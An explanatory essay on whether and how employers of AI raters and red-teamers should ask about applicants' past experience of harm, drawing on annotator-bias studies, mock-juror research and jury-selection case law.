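# Screening human raters and red-teamers whose personal experience of harm bears on their judgements

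## What raters and red-teamers do, and why they are asked about past harm

Companies and researchers who build or test AI systems pay raters to grade the systems' outputs and red-teamers to provoke harmful outputs on purpose, so that developers can fix the faults before the public encounters them. Much of this work concerns suicide, sexual violence, domestic abuse, harassment and hatred, and some of the people who do it have experienced such harm themselves. Those who hire them must decide whether that history should disqualify someone from grading, whether to ask about it, and how far to trust the answers. Little research addresses these questions directly. The closest substitutes are studies of jurors, whom courts question about their own past before a trial, and studies of how accurately people report trauma.

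A *rater* grades a model's outputs, usually against written criteria called a *rubric*. A *red-teamer* tries to make a model produce harmful output so that its developers can find and fix the fault. *Past experience of harm* means having been the target of the kind of harm that the graded outputs concern. It does not include witnessing that harm or knowing a victim, and answers on a hiring form will be unclear if the form doesn't separate these from direct experience.

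### How a grade comes about

In *SAFE-Teen*, for example, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to play teenagers in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots, and drew up a rubric of 22 criteria for a safe reply. One criterion requires the chatbot to get the user to immediate help when the risk of suicide is high. A chatbot that mentions a crisis line once and then moves on does not fully pass, because it must keep encouraging help until the teenager is safe.

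A rater using such a rubric reads the conversation and decides whether each criterion applies. If one does, the rater marks whether the chatbot met, partly met or missed it, and notes the messages that support the mark. In this study, ten clinicians graded 30 conversations, with three clinicians grading each conversation without seeing one another's answers. The researchers used the answer chosen by at least two of the three as the combined label. This produced a label for 612 of the 658 pairs of conversation and criterion. For the other 46, the three clinicians each gave a different answer.

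Many projects lack the resources to use majority voting for every item. For *CRADLE BENCH*, Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues (2025) had mental-health professionals label Reddit posts for signs of crisis such as suicidal thoughts, rape or child abuse. Two people labelled every post in the first three rounds, and the team discussed disagreements and refined the rubric. After that, one person labelled each post. A senior psychologist later reviewed the 131 of 600 test posts on which the human label differed from the outputs of two language models. Most of the test labels therefore rest on one person's judgement. If that person's history skews a label, there are no other raters to outvote it, as there would be in a majority vote of three.

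Raters also disagree for good reasons. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) asked three raters per comment what possibly toxic Reddit comments implied and about whom. The raters of 47 English comments then reviewed their differences. All three had originally given the same answer on 34% to 82% of these comments, depending on the question. After they corrected slips and accepted answers that were equally right, agreement rose to at least 72% on every question, and they attributed most of the remaining disagreement to different but defensible readings. Disagreeing with the majority is therefore not enough to show that a rater is biased or that past harm has affected their grades.

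A company can use raters' grades to hold back a model whose replies fail too often. Developers can also train a model to produce more of what raters scored well, in which case the model picks up any consistent lean in the grades. Increasingly, human grades are used to check an automated grader, a language model that applies the rubric to far more conversations than people could read. Mock and colleagues used the ten clinicians' majority labels on thirty conversations to choose between two such graders. The chosen grader matched 91% of the labels and went on to score all 32,555 conversations. The clinicians' judgements therefore helped determine how all of those conversations were graded, which is a reason to care who the clinicians were.

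How much a rater's personal lean matters depends on the use. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, had 27 doctors grade chatbot replies from 1 (safe and appropriate) to 10 (clearly harmful), and compared their grades with an automated grader's. The measure was correlation, which is 1 when two sets of grades rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Doctors correlated with the automated grader at 0.49 and with each other at only 0.41. The team concluded that the automated grader was at least as reliable as an independent clinical judgement. (The same numbers show how far apart licensed doctors can be with the same instructions in front of them.)

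The researchers subtracted each doctor's average grade from that doctor's grades before calculating these correlations, so a doctor who marked every reply two points too harshly would not have changed the result. A rater's general severity therefore matters little when checking whether an automated grader ranks replies sensibly, but it would matter a good deal if a company had decided to withhold any model whose average grade rose above a fixed number.

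### Where red-teaming differs

Raters judge finished outputs, while red-teamers try to elicit harmful ones by posing as users and switching approaches when the model refuses. Weilnhammer and colleagues describe the aim as getting the chatbot to break a predefined safety policy. They see the freedom to adapt during the conversation as the method's advantage over a fixed list of test questions, but note that the work is laborious and hard to standardise, and that red-teamers may settle into stock tactics that no real user would try.

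Rating and red-teaming make different demands on someone who has experienced harm. A rater on a self-harm project reads a despairing message and the chatbot's answer. A red-teamer on the same project writes the despairing message, perhaps dozens in a day, and on a harassment project may have to write as the harasser. Personal experience of the harm could make these messages more realistic, but it could also make writing them painful.

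Red-teamers often grade their own attempts as well, recording after each conversation whether the model failed and how badly. The same person then designs the test and judges the result, and a red-teamer whose pay or standing depends on finding failures has a motive to see them, whatever their past. In the automated version of red-teaming that Weilnhammer and colleagues built, one language model plays the user and a second scores the replies. An employer can likewise give the two tasks to different people, so someone unsuited to grading replies on a topic may still be well suited to testing the model on it.

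### Three reasons for asking

An employer may ask applicants about past harm for any of three reasons. *Conflict screening* aims to keep people from grading certain outputs if they have a conflict of interest, meaning a personal stake or tie that could make their grades depart from the rubric. *Welfare screening* aims to keep applicants from work that is likely to distress or injure them. *Experience-based recruitment* seeks out people who have suffered the harm because of what they know about it.

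Suppose a woman applies to grade chatbot replies about self-harm. Her brother died by suicide six years ago. She now helps run a group for bereaved families and says she can read about the subject without distress. A strict conflict-of-interest screen would flag her because she has a close personal tie to the subject of the rubric. She could still be hired if she accepted *recusal*, which means skipping the suicide items while staying in the rater pool. A welfare screen would probably let her through. A recruiter looking for lived experience would put her at the top of the list, reasoning that she may notice a warning sign that other raters miss.

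If her brother had died three months ago instead, the welfare screen should make the employer hesitate, but the other two answers would be much the same. If he died six years ago but her family is suing the company whose chatbot she would grade, she has a conflict of interest by any definition, however composed or insightful she is.

One question on an application form cannot serve all three purposes. If the form asks "Has suicide affected you or your family?", her "yes" counts against her for one purpose, calls for a further conversation for another, and counts in her favour for the third. She cannot tell which purpose the question serves, so she has to guess what the employer wants to hear. If the form asked only whether she had ever harmed herself, she would truthfully answer "no" and the employer would miss her history, because under the definition above she is a victim's relative and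 has no past experience of harm.

### What published evaluations disclose about their raters

The four evaluations already mentioned are all recent and deal with distressing material. They are not a representative sample, and none of them documents the day-to-day grading that AI companies buy from contractors. In two of them, Byun and colleagues and Schouten and colleagues, people labelled Reddit posts. These two are good examples of how researchers recruit and question raters, but they are less informative about the grading itself, since deciding whether a person is in danger differs from deciding whether a chatbot answered that person safely. The table shows what each team discloses about its raters and their work.

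| Evaluation | Material graded | Raters and qualifications | Personal history | Exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byun and colleagues | Reddit posts about suicide, self-harm, rape, abuse and harassment | Four mental-health professionals with expertise in trauma | No question mentioned | None mentioned; raters had to pass training and qualification checks |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Chatbot replies to simulated users with mental-health problems | 27 doctors, licences checked against professional registers | No question mentioned | Two statistical rules, set in advance; no doctor met either |
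| Mock and colleagues | Chatbot conversations with simulated teenagers | Ten of the project's 12 clinicians | No question mentioned | None mentioned; seven of the 12 got the job after a paid trial |
| Schouten and colleagues | Reddit comments in six languages | 17 university staff, doctoral candidates and students | Asked whether raters had been targets of toxic language, and whether they had viewed it | None mentioned; students could stop if exposure became too much |

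When the raters were clinicians, the researchers vetted their professional credentials carefully. Mock and colleagues received over 100 applications, interviewed 19 people, and wanted both a clinical licence and direct experience of treating adolescents. The paper reports that the clinicians' expertise includes suicide, self-harm, trauma and abuse, all encountered through their work. Weilnhammer and colleagues checked each licence number by hand and list their doctors' country, sex, ethnicity, age and specialty, though most doctors gave no specialty and psychiatry is not among those the paper names. A licence is evidence of training, but it doesn't show whether a doctor has ever been suicidal or has lost a brother, which, by the logic of conflict screening, would matter as much in a doctor as in anyone else.

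The two exclusion rules in the doctors' study illustrate what researchers usually worry about. One would have removed any doctor whose grades barely varied, a sign of inattention. The other would have removed any doctor who happened to see too narrow a range of replies, as scored by the automated grader. A rater with a strong personal stake who graded attentively and severely would have passed both. The paper's statement of competing interests covers the authors, one of whom works for Microsoft, but not the doctors. The instruction sheet, which the paper reprints in full, explains the rating scales and gives worked examples, but it doesn't say what to do if an item upsets the reader. The job advertisement or a consent form may have given that advice.

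Only Schouten and colleagues report having asked about past harm. They wanted an indication of the biases their raters might have, and followed a recommendation in Vidgen and Derczynski's 2020 review of datasets of abusive language. Conflict screening has the same motive, but the team used the answers for disclosure and, as far as the paper reports, did not exclude anyone because of them. Of the 17 raters, 11 said they had never been the target of toxic language, five said they had (two of them extensively), and one left the question blank. The 17 people listed filled all 18 grading places (three for each of six languages, with one person filling two), so all five who had been targets went on to grade.

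All five raters who reported having been targets were among the 12 students, so a rule against past experience of harm would have removed close to half of that group, including two of the three raters for German. Being insulted or abused online is common, and the more common a harm is, the more raters such a rule excludes. It is harder to tell what the answers show about bias, because the team's close study of disagreement covered only the English comments, and none of the three English raters reported having been a target (one gave no answer).

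Disclosure also puts raters' privacy at risk. The paper prints each rater's answer under a code, and a second table gives age band, country, religion and sexuality under the same codes. Because the university is named and each language had three raters, a colleague could probably work out who gave which answer.

As far as their account shows, Byun and colleagues did not ask their raters about past harm. Under their rubric, raters were to label a post only if the writer had personally been through the crisis. "I was raped" counts, but a post about a friend's rape does not, and neither does one from a writer who saw a parent being hit. An employer could usefully borrow this distinction, almost word for word, to ask applicants about harm they have experienced themselves, as opposed to harm they have witnessed or that happened to someone they know.

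None of this amounts to a rule that someone else could adopt. A brief preliminary search found no published rule from an AI laboratory, rating platform or standards body on when past harm should exclude a person from grading. This is weak evidence that none exists, since a short search can miss things and companies may keep such rules in private instructions to their contractors. For now, an employer who wants a rule will probably have to write it without a public model to copy.

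## How past experience of harm changes people's judgements

Excluding people with past experience of harm makes sense only if they grade differently from everyone else. The most direct evidence concerns online comments, so applying it to raters of chatbot replies means extrapolating. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) paid 17,280 people in the United States to rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan. Raters who said they had been the target of similar comments were more likely to call a comment toxic, while those who said they had seen similar comments were less likely to.

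### Targets and witnesses of online abuse

Each participant rated how toxic they personally found 20 comments, using a five-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely" and no rubric. The researchers counted "moderately toxic" and above as a toxic rating. They then estimated how much each trait of the rater changed the odds of a toxic rating, holding age, gender, politics, religion, education and the rater's other answers constant.

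The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An *odds ratio* is the odds of an answer in one group divided by its odds in another. The odds ratio for a toxic rating was 1.483 for having been a target and 0.780 for having witnessed toxic comments.

The odds ratio of 1.483 means that a target's odds of rating a comment as toxic are 48% higher, which is a smaller increase than being 48% more likely to do so. If someone with neither experience has a 30% chance of rating a comment as toxic, the odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 1.483 gives a target odds of 0.64, which is a chance of 0.64 ÷ 1.64, or 39%. The same steps with the odds ratio for witnesses give 25%. Over 20 such comments, a person with neither experience would call six toxic on average, a target about eight and a witness five. The table repeats the calculation for other starting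 points and follows the model's assumption that the two effects multiply when one person has both experiences.

| Neither experience | Witness only | Target only | Target and witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 14% | 11% |
| 30% | 25% | 39% | 33% |
| 50% | 44% | 60% | 54% |
| 80% | 76% | 86% | 82% |

The right-hand column applies to most targets, since few people can have been abused online without seeing any abuse there. In the survey, 77% of participants had seen such comments and 29% had been targets. For people with both experiences the effects nearly cancel, leaving 33% against 30% for people with neither. The gap is wider, 33% against 25%, when the comparison is with people who have only witnessed abuse, the largest group in the survey. An application form that asks whether someone has "experienced or witnessed" abuse therefore groups together people who lean in opposite directions.

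Some ordinary traits were associated with larger shifts in ratings than having been a target was, and others with only somewhat smaller ones. People who called religion very important had 1.840 times the odds of rating something as toxic, compared with people for whom it was unimportant. The figure was 1.644 for LGBTQ+ participants, 1.365 for people with an advanced degree (compared with those who stopped at high school) and 1.330 for parents. An employer who excluded targets because of the size of their shift would have a stronger case for excluding very religious people, and nearly as strong a case for excluding parents.

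Kumar and colleagues offer tentative reasons why targets and witnesses differ. Targets may sympathise with the person a comment is aimed at and so judge it more strictly, while witnesses may compare it with worse comments they remember and let it pass. The survey did not test either explanation.

The order of the questions could also produce the pattern. Participants rated the comments first, then answered two questions about whether they had past experience of comments "similar to" those. People who were shocked by the comments would be less likely to say they had seen similar ones than people who thought them ordinary, and that alone would make witnesses look lenient. A person who had just called ten comments toxic might also be more likely to remember an old insult as abuse, which would make targets look severe. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that the ratings may have influenced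 the answers, but they cannot tell from their data by how much.

The choice of comments probably enlarged the differences too, because the team deliberately included more of the kinds that people had disagreed about in a pilot. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) goes further by collecting posts that contain no slurs or threats and look like policy talk or a factual claim, but that a person with direct experience of the targeted group's situation would plausibly read differently. It warns that any effect found on such posts is an upper limit on the effect to expect with ordinary material.

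Their selection rule also separates two effects that a toxicity score combines. Past experience might lower a person's threshold for calling a given meaning harmful, or it might change how they interpret the words. Most readers would take "I know what time you finish work" as small talk, but someone who was once stalked could read it as a threat. Kumar and colleagues' figures are weak evidence that interpretation plays some part. When participants had already rated a comment toxic, targets were more likely than others to classify it as a threat (an odds ratio of 1.592), while the ratios for insult, profanity, identity attack and sexual harassment were all below 1.3. However, a lower tolerance for menacing language would produce the same figures.

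Raters of AI outputs usually answer a narrower question than "how toxic do you personally find this?", and the wording of the question affects the answer. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people both how harmful they found AI-generated images and how harmful others would find them. Ratings of harm to others were consistently higher. A rater checking whether a chatbot urged a suicidal teenager to get immediate help has less room for personal reaction than someone judging how toxic a tweet feels. The difference between targets and other raters is therefore probably smaller under a well-written rubric, though none of these researchers tested that.

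### Newer studies of raters

The closest study to a repeat of the 2021 result with AI material is *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which recruited 100 people through the research platform Prolific. Each person rated the same 150 chatbot requests, many of them borderline, from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). One request, for example, asked which objects the academic literature most often records in self-harm incidents. Participants also answered questionnaires about their background, values and empathy. Among the raters' traits, the two strongest predictors of a high harm rating were more experience of online toxicity and frequent use of social media.

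This result points in the same direction as the 2021 finding, with some reservations. Li and colleagues report online toxicity experience as a single trait, so their result doesn't separate targets from witnesses. Their result for social media use is also hard to reconcile with the idea that seeing a lot of abuse makes people lenient, since heavy users presumably see more of it but rated more severely. Because a rater's traits are the same across all their ratings, the sample for testing the effect of a trait is only 100 people, however many ratings they gave. The statistical model allowed for some requests being more harmful than others but did not include a separate baseline for each rater, which probably makes the findings about raters look firmer than they are.

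All the raters' traits together explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, while the features of the requests explained about 27% in a separate model. Li and colleagues point out that they partly built in this difference by choosing requests that ranged from harmless to appalling. Even so, the request affects the rating far more than the rater's background does.

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, re-examined four collections of ratings of harmful language, including the one from 2021, and gave each rater a baseline to allow for some people rating everything more harshly than others. Without that step, a few harsh raters who happen to share a trait can make the trait look important. In two of the other collections, with 262 and 1,385 raters, no trait of the raters made a reliable difference by itself. Most of the reliable effects concerned the text, such as how many hateful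 words it contained.

The traits in those two collections were mainly demographic characteristics and attitudes, so this result is not a failed replication of the finding about targets. Kumar and colleagues' model made a rougher allowance for differences among raters by widening its margins of error when ratings varied more than chance would predict. Their study had more than 17,000 participants, so the association they found is very unlikely to be due to sampling chance, but its size is less certain. Maurer and colleagues report that the patterns varied considerably between collections and urge caution about applying any of them to new material.

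### Victims as mock jurors

Courts have more experience of this problem than AI companies do. Before a trial for a sexual offence, American lawyers routinely ask prospective jurors about their own history during *voir dire*, the questioning meant to find people who may be biased. Psychologists study the effect of that history with *mock jurors*, research participants who read or watch a trial and give a verdict. Culhane, Hosch and Weaver examined this effect among victims of crime in general in *Crime Victims Serving as Jurors* (2004). The studies most relevant to grading material about abuse concern sexual offences.

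The largest body of evidence comes from Tayler Jones, Bette Bottoms and Margaret Stevenson, who in 2020 combined nine mock-trial studies of child sexual abuse involving a total of 2,447 undergraduates. They describe the work in The Jury Expert, a magazine about jury research and trial practice. Depending on the study, participants watched a video of a child's testimony or read a summary or transcript. They rated how believable the child was, gave a verdict and said how confident they were in it. The researchers merged the verdict and confidence rating into a single measure of guilt.

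Participants had answered the questions about their own past in what looked like an unrelated task, often weeks or months before the trial. This largely removes the timing problem in the 2021 survey, because a verdict cannot influence an answer given a month earlier. Separate questions asked about unwanted sexual contact before the age of 18, unwanted sexual contact as an adult, and knowing someone else who had been abused. Of the participants, 14% reported abuse in childhood, 17% reported abuse at any age, and 43% reported either being abused or knowing a victim.

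Mock jurors who had been abused as children found the child in the case more believable and leaned further towards a guilty verdict, effects that Jones and her colleagues call small to moderate. These effects seem to work through empathy. On an 11-item questionnaire, abused participants expressed more empathy for child victims in general, and participants with more of this empathy were more likely to believe the particular child and to convict. Among abused participants, those with little empathy were less likely to convict than those with a lot, and other research had found the same among people who had not been abused. A history of abuse is therefore a rough guide to empathy for child victims, which researchers can measure directly.

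When the researchers widened the group to include people abused as adults and people who only knew a victim, the differences kept their direction but shrank, especially for guilt. If the pattern also holds for suicide and for grading, which nobody has checked, the applicant's loss of her brother to suicide should shift her grades less than her own past self-harm would.

*More Severe Juror Sexual Abuse Strengthens Empathy for Child Sexual Abuse Victims* (2025) extends the 2020 work and links more severe abuse to greater empathy. But in a 2022 dissertation, Jones (by then publishing as Cieminski) found that the severity of jurors' abuse was unrelated to their judgements of the case. These results are hard to reconcile if empathy drives verdicts, because jurors with more empathy should then convict more often. The extra empathy may be too slight to affect verdicts, or empathy may explain less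 than the 2020 analysis suggests. The null result gives employers a reason not to ask applicants how severe their experience was. That question is far more intrusive than asking only whether they have had such an experience, and the juror research gives little reason to expect the answer to predict their grades.

Most mock-trial research leaves out the discussion that real jurors have before they decide. Lilley, Willmott and Mojtahedi (2023) included it in *Juror characteristics on trial*. They showed a 22-minute video, based on a real case of alleged rape by a former partner, to nine groups of 12 people recruited on a university campus in England. Each person gave a private verdict, discussed the case with the group for up to half an hour, and then gave a second private verdict.

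Ten of the 108 participants had been victims of a serious sexual offence. Before discussion, eight of the ten said "guilty", as did 52 of the other 98. The gap widened during discussion, after which nine of the ten victims and 45 of the others said "guilty". After adjusting for attitudes, personality and demographics, the researchers estimated that victims' odds of saying "guilty" were 4.7 times those of other participants before discussion and 20.4 times afterwards. Only the second estimate was statistically significant.

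The figure of 20.4 is misleading without its margin of error, which runs from 1.48 to 283. Lilley and colleagues say that the small number of victims probably inflated it. The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 11, which would have fallen below 5 if just one of the nine victims who voted "guilty" had voted the other way. The study is consistent with a real difference that persists after discussion, but it provides almost no information about the size of that difference.

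Two other results from the same experiment deserve more attention than the headline figure. First, agreement with myths about rape, such as the belief that women often make accusations out of spite, predicted verdicts before and after discussion. A juror whose score was one standard deviation (about 22 points) higher than another's had roughly a third of the odds of convicting. That estimate draws on all 108 participants and is much more secure than the one for victims. Second, after discussion, people who scored low on a general measure of emotional responsiveness to others were more likely to convict, the reverse of what the child-abuse studies would suggest. The scales differ, since one measures concern for child victims and the other measures feeling for people in general. Still, it would be unwise to assume as a general rule that raters with more empathy judge more harshly.

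Students also make up most of the participants in these two bodies of work. *Mock jurors' personal connection to sexual assault victimization* (2025) instead surveyed 483 registered voters in the south-eastern United States by telephone, with an average age of 62. It compared people who had been sexually assaulted, people close to someone who had been, and people with no such connection. Participants rated how likely they would be to convict in several short hypothetical cases.

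The three groups' answers differed slightly on cases where the victim knew the attacker, did not physically resist or was using substances. Calculated from the published test results, personal connection accounted for about 2% to 4% of the variation in answers that remained after adjustment for sex, age and race. These tests show that the groups' averages differ, but not which group's is higher. The groups did not differ reliably in their estimates of how many rape reports are false, which averaged 26%. The researchers conclude that people close to a victim are no more biased than anyone else and belong on juries in such cases.

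Lilley and colleagues add that most earlier studies had found little link between jurors' experience of sexual violence and their verdicts. Overall, the jury research suggests that people who have been abused lean modestly towards the alleged victim, most clearly in cases of child abuse. People who know a victim seem to lean the same way, but less strongly, and the evidence for this is less certain.

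Much of what the jury studies found may not carry over to grading. A juror in a sexual assault trial often must decide which of two people is telling the truth, and in the child-abuse studies empathy affects judgements partly by making one of them more believable. A rater of chatbot replies seldom faces that choice, because nobody disputes what the chatbot wrote. Past harm could still affect grading in other ways. A rater who takes the user's distress more seriously might judge the risk to be higher and mark a cautious but cold reply more harshly. But a rater who remembers how unhelpful a recited hotline number felt might favour a warm reply that the rubric fails. The jury studies don't show which of these effects to expect.

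### Why group identity is a poor stand-in for experience

Researchers often record raters' ethnicity, gender or sexuality and treat it as a sign of what they have lived through. An employer might likewise assume that a gay rater has probably suffered homophobic abuse and will rate such abuse severely. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) provides a good test of that assumption. The study started with 2,520 machine-written posts about eight groups and added invented conversations around many of them, which produced 6,822 items. Three members of the group concerned and three outsiders rated each item, with 828 raters in all.

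Members of the group a post was about disagreed with outsiders about whether it was toxic on 27.5% of the items. Members gave the higher ratings for posts about Asian people, but outsiders gave the higher ratings for posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. For posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, outsiders missed harm that members saw about as often as they saw harm that members didn't. If members had experienced more abuse, and that experience made people rate more severely, members should have given the higher ratings for every group. Adding the surrounding conversation brought members and outsiders closer together on posts about Asian and Black people and pushed them further apart on posts about every other group.

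In Kumar and colleagues' 2021 survey, LGBTQ+ participants had 1.644 times the odds of calling a random comment toxic. But in Suvarna and colleagues' study, LGBTQ+ raters judged posts about LGBTQ+ people less harshly than outsiders did. Kumar and colleagues asked for personal reactions to comments on any subject, while Suvarna and colleagues asked whether a post would be toxic to the group it was about. Members may recognise a joke or a reclaimed word that outsiders take for an insult, and outsiders may be more cautious when judging on someone else's behalf. Whatever the reason, an employer who knew only that an applicant was gay could not predict whether she would grade more or less harshly than other raters.

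Suvarna and colleagues caution that a group's average hides the range of views within it. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of slurs that communities have reclaimed, makes the same objection to comparing group members with outsiders, because doing so assumes that all people of colour, for instance, experience hate in the same way.

The 2021 figures also show that identity and experience are statistically separate. The odds ratio of 1.644 for LGBTQ+ participants is adjusted for whether they had been targets, and the ratio of 1.483 for targets is adjusted for sexuality, race, gender and age. Demographic data are therefore of little use for learning about past harm. The same caution applies to studies that sort people by demographic group, such as the 2024 STAR study of red-teaming by Weidinger and colleagues.

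### Cause, accuracy and the individual rater

Researchers cannot randomly assign people to be abused, so none of these studies is a true experiment on the effect of past harm. People who have been targets differ from other people in many ways. For example, Li and colleagues found that raters who were not heterosexual reported more experience of online toxicity. Kumar and colleagues adjusted for sexuality and many other factors, but not for how much time people spent online, which affects both how much abuse they encounter and how they interpret it.

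A general readiness to describe things as abuse is harder to rule out. Suppose two people received the same cruel message ten years ago, and one thinks of it as harassment while the other thinks of it as a bad joke. The first will say that she has been a target and will probably rate more comments as toxic today, even if the message changed neither of them. Asking about the past well before the rating task doesn't solve this, because she would already have had that readiness when she answered. Precise questions help. The jury researchers' wording ("sexual contact that you did not want") leaves less to interpretation than a question about comments "similar to" others.

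An employer who only wants to predict grades does not need to know why two groups of raters differ. Not knowing which group is right is a more serious problem, and the difference alone does not show this. Suppose a target flags 39 of 100 chatbot replies as harmful and another rater flags 30. If 30 replies really break the rubric, the target may have caught them all and wrongly flagged nine more. If 39 do, the other rater has missed at least nine. Whether the difference counts as bias depends on how many replies really break the rubric, which the raters' totals do not show.

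None of the studies of raters had an independent answer key that could settle this. Suvarna and colleagues treated group members' ratings as correct and trained automated filters on different sets of labels. The filter trained on members' labels agreed with members on 75.2% of the 669 test items, against 72.3% for the filter trained on outsiders' labels and 74.9% for one trained on a majority vote of both. Using members' labels as the standard favoured the first filter, and its lead over the majority-vote filter was about two items. The jury studies also lacked an independent answer key. Several used invented or re-enacted testimony, and even a real court's verdict would not prove what had happened.

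A difference between averages is also not enough to predict how a particular applicant will grade. If "small to moderate" has its usual statistical meaning, the averages of the abused and non-abused mock jurors were between a fifth and a half of a standard deviation apart. A randomly chosen abused juror would then lean further towards conviction than a randomly chosen non-abused juror 56% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. Lilley and colleagues built a model from ten facts about each juror, including personality scores and beliefs about rape, and it still misclassified one in five final verdicts among the jurors whose answers they had used to build it. Jones and her co-authors say in The Jury Expert that they cannot predict a juror's verdict from that person's abuse history.

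## Deciding when past harm should exclude someone from grading

An employer deciding whom to exclude needs to know why a rater's grades differ, which matters more than how much they differ. A rater who has suffered harm may grade a reply differently from her colleagues because she has made an error, knows something they don't, or values different things.

### Error, knowledge and value

An *error* is a grade that the rubric does not support. Suppose a criterion requires the chatbot to keep encouraging a suicidal teenager to get help until the teenager is safe. The chatbot does so in every message, but in a flat, official tone. A rater fails it because the tone reminds her of a helpline worker who once brushed her off. Her grade is an error, even if an understandable one, because the criterion doesn't mention tone.

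Raters may also disagree because one of them knows something the others don't, and this can be hard to tell apart from other kinds of disagreement. For example, a woman tells a chatbot that her former partner is threatening her, and it advises her to delete his messages and change her number. Two raters pass the reply as calm and practical. A third, who was once stalked, fails it because the police may need the messages as evidence. If the criterion is that advice must not leave the user less safe, the third rater is right and the other two are wrong.

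Raters who know the same facts can still disagree over *values* where the rubric's wording leaves room for it. If a criterion requires "a compassionate reply", one rater may want a helpline number in the first sentence, while another may feel that giving the number so early amounts to sending the person away.

Error is the only sufficient reason to exclude a rater. Excluding people for what they know makes the grades worse. If a developer excludes them for their values, it settles an open question about the rubric by removing one side, and it may never notice that the question was open. A developer with a firm view on giving helpline numbers early should write it into the rubric. A rater who then keeps grading by her own preference is making errors, and the employer can treat them as such.

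Asking raters for their reasons usually shows why they disagree. A rater who has made an error should change her grade when someone shows her the criterion. If she knows something the others don't, they should change theirs when they hear it. If nobody changes their grade and both sides can point to the criterion's wording, they probably disagree about values. This check can fail, because people can find a respectable reason for a grade they gave on impulse, and a survivor who knows one case very well may be wrong about cases in general. A specialist should check a claim such as "stalkers always get worse when you block them" before anyone changes a grade because of it.

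### The case for exclusion

Developers compare versions of a model over months or years, and a change of rater can look like a change in the model. In the earlier worked example, the target of online abuse flags 39% of borderline replies. If that rater graded the old version of a chatbot and one who flags 30% graded the new version, harmful replies would appear to fall by nearly a quarter even though the model's behaviour had not changed. A rubric would probably narrow that gap, and keeping the same raters on both versions would remove it. But contractors leave, and an employer who wants to replace them without shifting the results has a reason to recruit people who grade alike.

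Appearances matter too. People will believe a published safety score only if they trust those who produced it, and a critic who learns that a grader had suffered the harm in question can easily object, whether or not her grades were sound. Courts have long accepted a version of this reasoning. In 1807 Chief Justice John Marshall explained that the law bars some jurors who sincerely say they are unprejudiced, because "in general persons in a similar situation would feel prejudice".

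The more troubling possibility is that a rater bases grades on one remembered event. In *United States v. Torres* (1997), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, described two prospective jurors who had each generalised from one killer to a whole class of witnesses. The trial concerned laundered heroin money. One man, whose second cousin had been murdered by a drug dealer, said that he would doubt any drug dealer who testified. The other, whose friend had been killed by a drug addict, said that he would not believe such witnesses "no matter what they said".

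A rater whose abuser always apologised beautifully may distrust every warm apology from a chatbot. This bias is harder to correct than general harshness, because subtracting each rater's average grade, as in the study of 27 doctors, does not remove a bias that affects only certain replies.

Former federal prosecutor Andrew Lelling raised another worry when a juror who had helped convict Ghislaine Maxwell of sex trafficking disclosed that he had been abused as a child. Fortune (2022) quotes Lelling as saying that jurors whose own experience resonates strongly with the crime may be "too influential in the jury room". The same worry applies to rating teams that discuss their disagreements before settling a label, because a colleague may find it hard to contradict someone who says, "This happened to me." Raters who grade separately can't influence one another in this way.

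Finally, an employer choosing among a hundred qualified applicants does not have to prove that any of them is biased. If excluding someone would avoid a small chance of skewed grades with almost no downside, it seems reasonable to do so. This argument is strongest when the harm is rare and the pool is large, and it weakens quickly for common harms such as online abuse.

### The case against exclusion

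In *Victims as Fact-Finders* (2025), the law professor Emily Spottswood criticises keeping crime victims off criminal juries. She acknowledges that systematic data on jury selection are scarce, but court cases and empirical research suggest that judges routinely allow questions about victimisation. High percentages of judges and lawyers also consider victimisation a proper reason to exclude someone. Spottswood argues that excluding victims undermines the jury's legitimacy and signals to them that society thinks less of them.

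Spottswood's argument about accuracy bears more directly on grading. She denies that excluding victims makes verdicts more accurate, and argues that their experience can help them tell true accusations from false ones. The mock-trial studies can't confirm this, because they had no independent way to establish which verdicts were correct. Skill at judging accusations also doesn't transfer directly to judging chatbot replies, but relevant experience can still help graders. A person who has been stalked may know which advice backfires, and an employer can check that knowledge reply by reply.

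Spottswood also rejects the assumption that victims' empathy for other victims is improper while other people's lower empathy is normal. The researchers who combined nine mock-trial studies make the same point in The Jury Expert. They note that their result also means that people who had not been abused felt less empathy for child victims and acquitted more often than people who had been abused, and they ask why anyone should consider that impartial. The data show that the two groups differ, but not that either is neutral.

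The evidence does not support excluding survivors and treating everyone else's grades as the standard, nor does it support treating survivors' grades as correct. The standard has to rest on something other than the majority's habits, such as a clear rubric, a record of what happened to users, or experts whose reasons others can examine.

The same researchers distinguish bias from judgement shaped by experience. In law, they write, a biased juror cannot weigh the evidence fairly and apply the law to it. Everyone draws on experience to make sense of evidence, and courts expect jurors to do so. The researchers know of no evidence that past abuse prevents jurors from using the evidence and the law. That is a fair account of the research, but it offers limited reassurance, because the mock-trial studies measured which side people favoured and were not designed to detect whether someone had stopped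 weighing the evidence.

The case for excluding everyone who has experienced harm is weak. An employer may want similar raters for consistency, or raters whom outsiders will trust, but neither reason shows that people with past experience of harm grade worse. Grades do get worse when a rater's memory of an event overrides the rubric, but this is true only of particular people, and an employer can look for it in their work. Whether to exclude someone therefore depends on details that an employer can't learn from a yes-or-no question about their past.

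### Where the comparison with juries fails

Jury selection protects a defendant who may go to prison. A chatbot has no right to an impartial rater, and nobody is convicted because of a grade. A poor safety score can still cost a developer money, so fairness to the developer matters somewhat. Criminal courts also treat a wrongful conviction as worse than a wrongful acquittal, which is a reason to worry more about jurors who lean towards conviction. In grading, missing a danger may be worse than raising a false alarm, and a developer who thinks so has less reason to worry about a severe rater.

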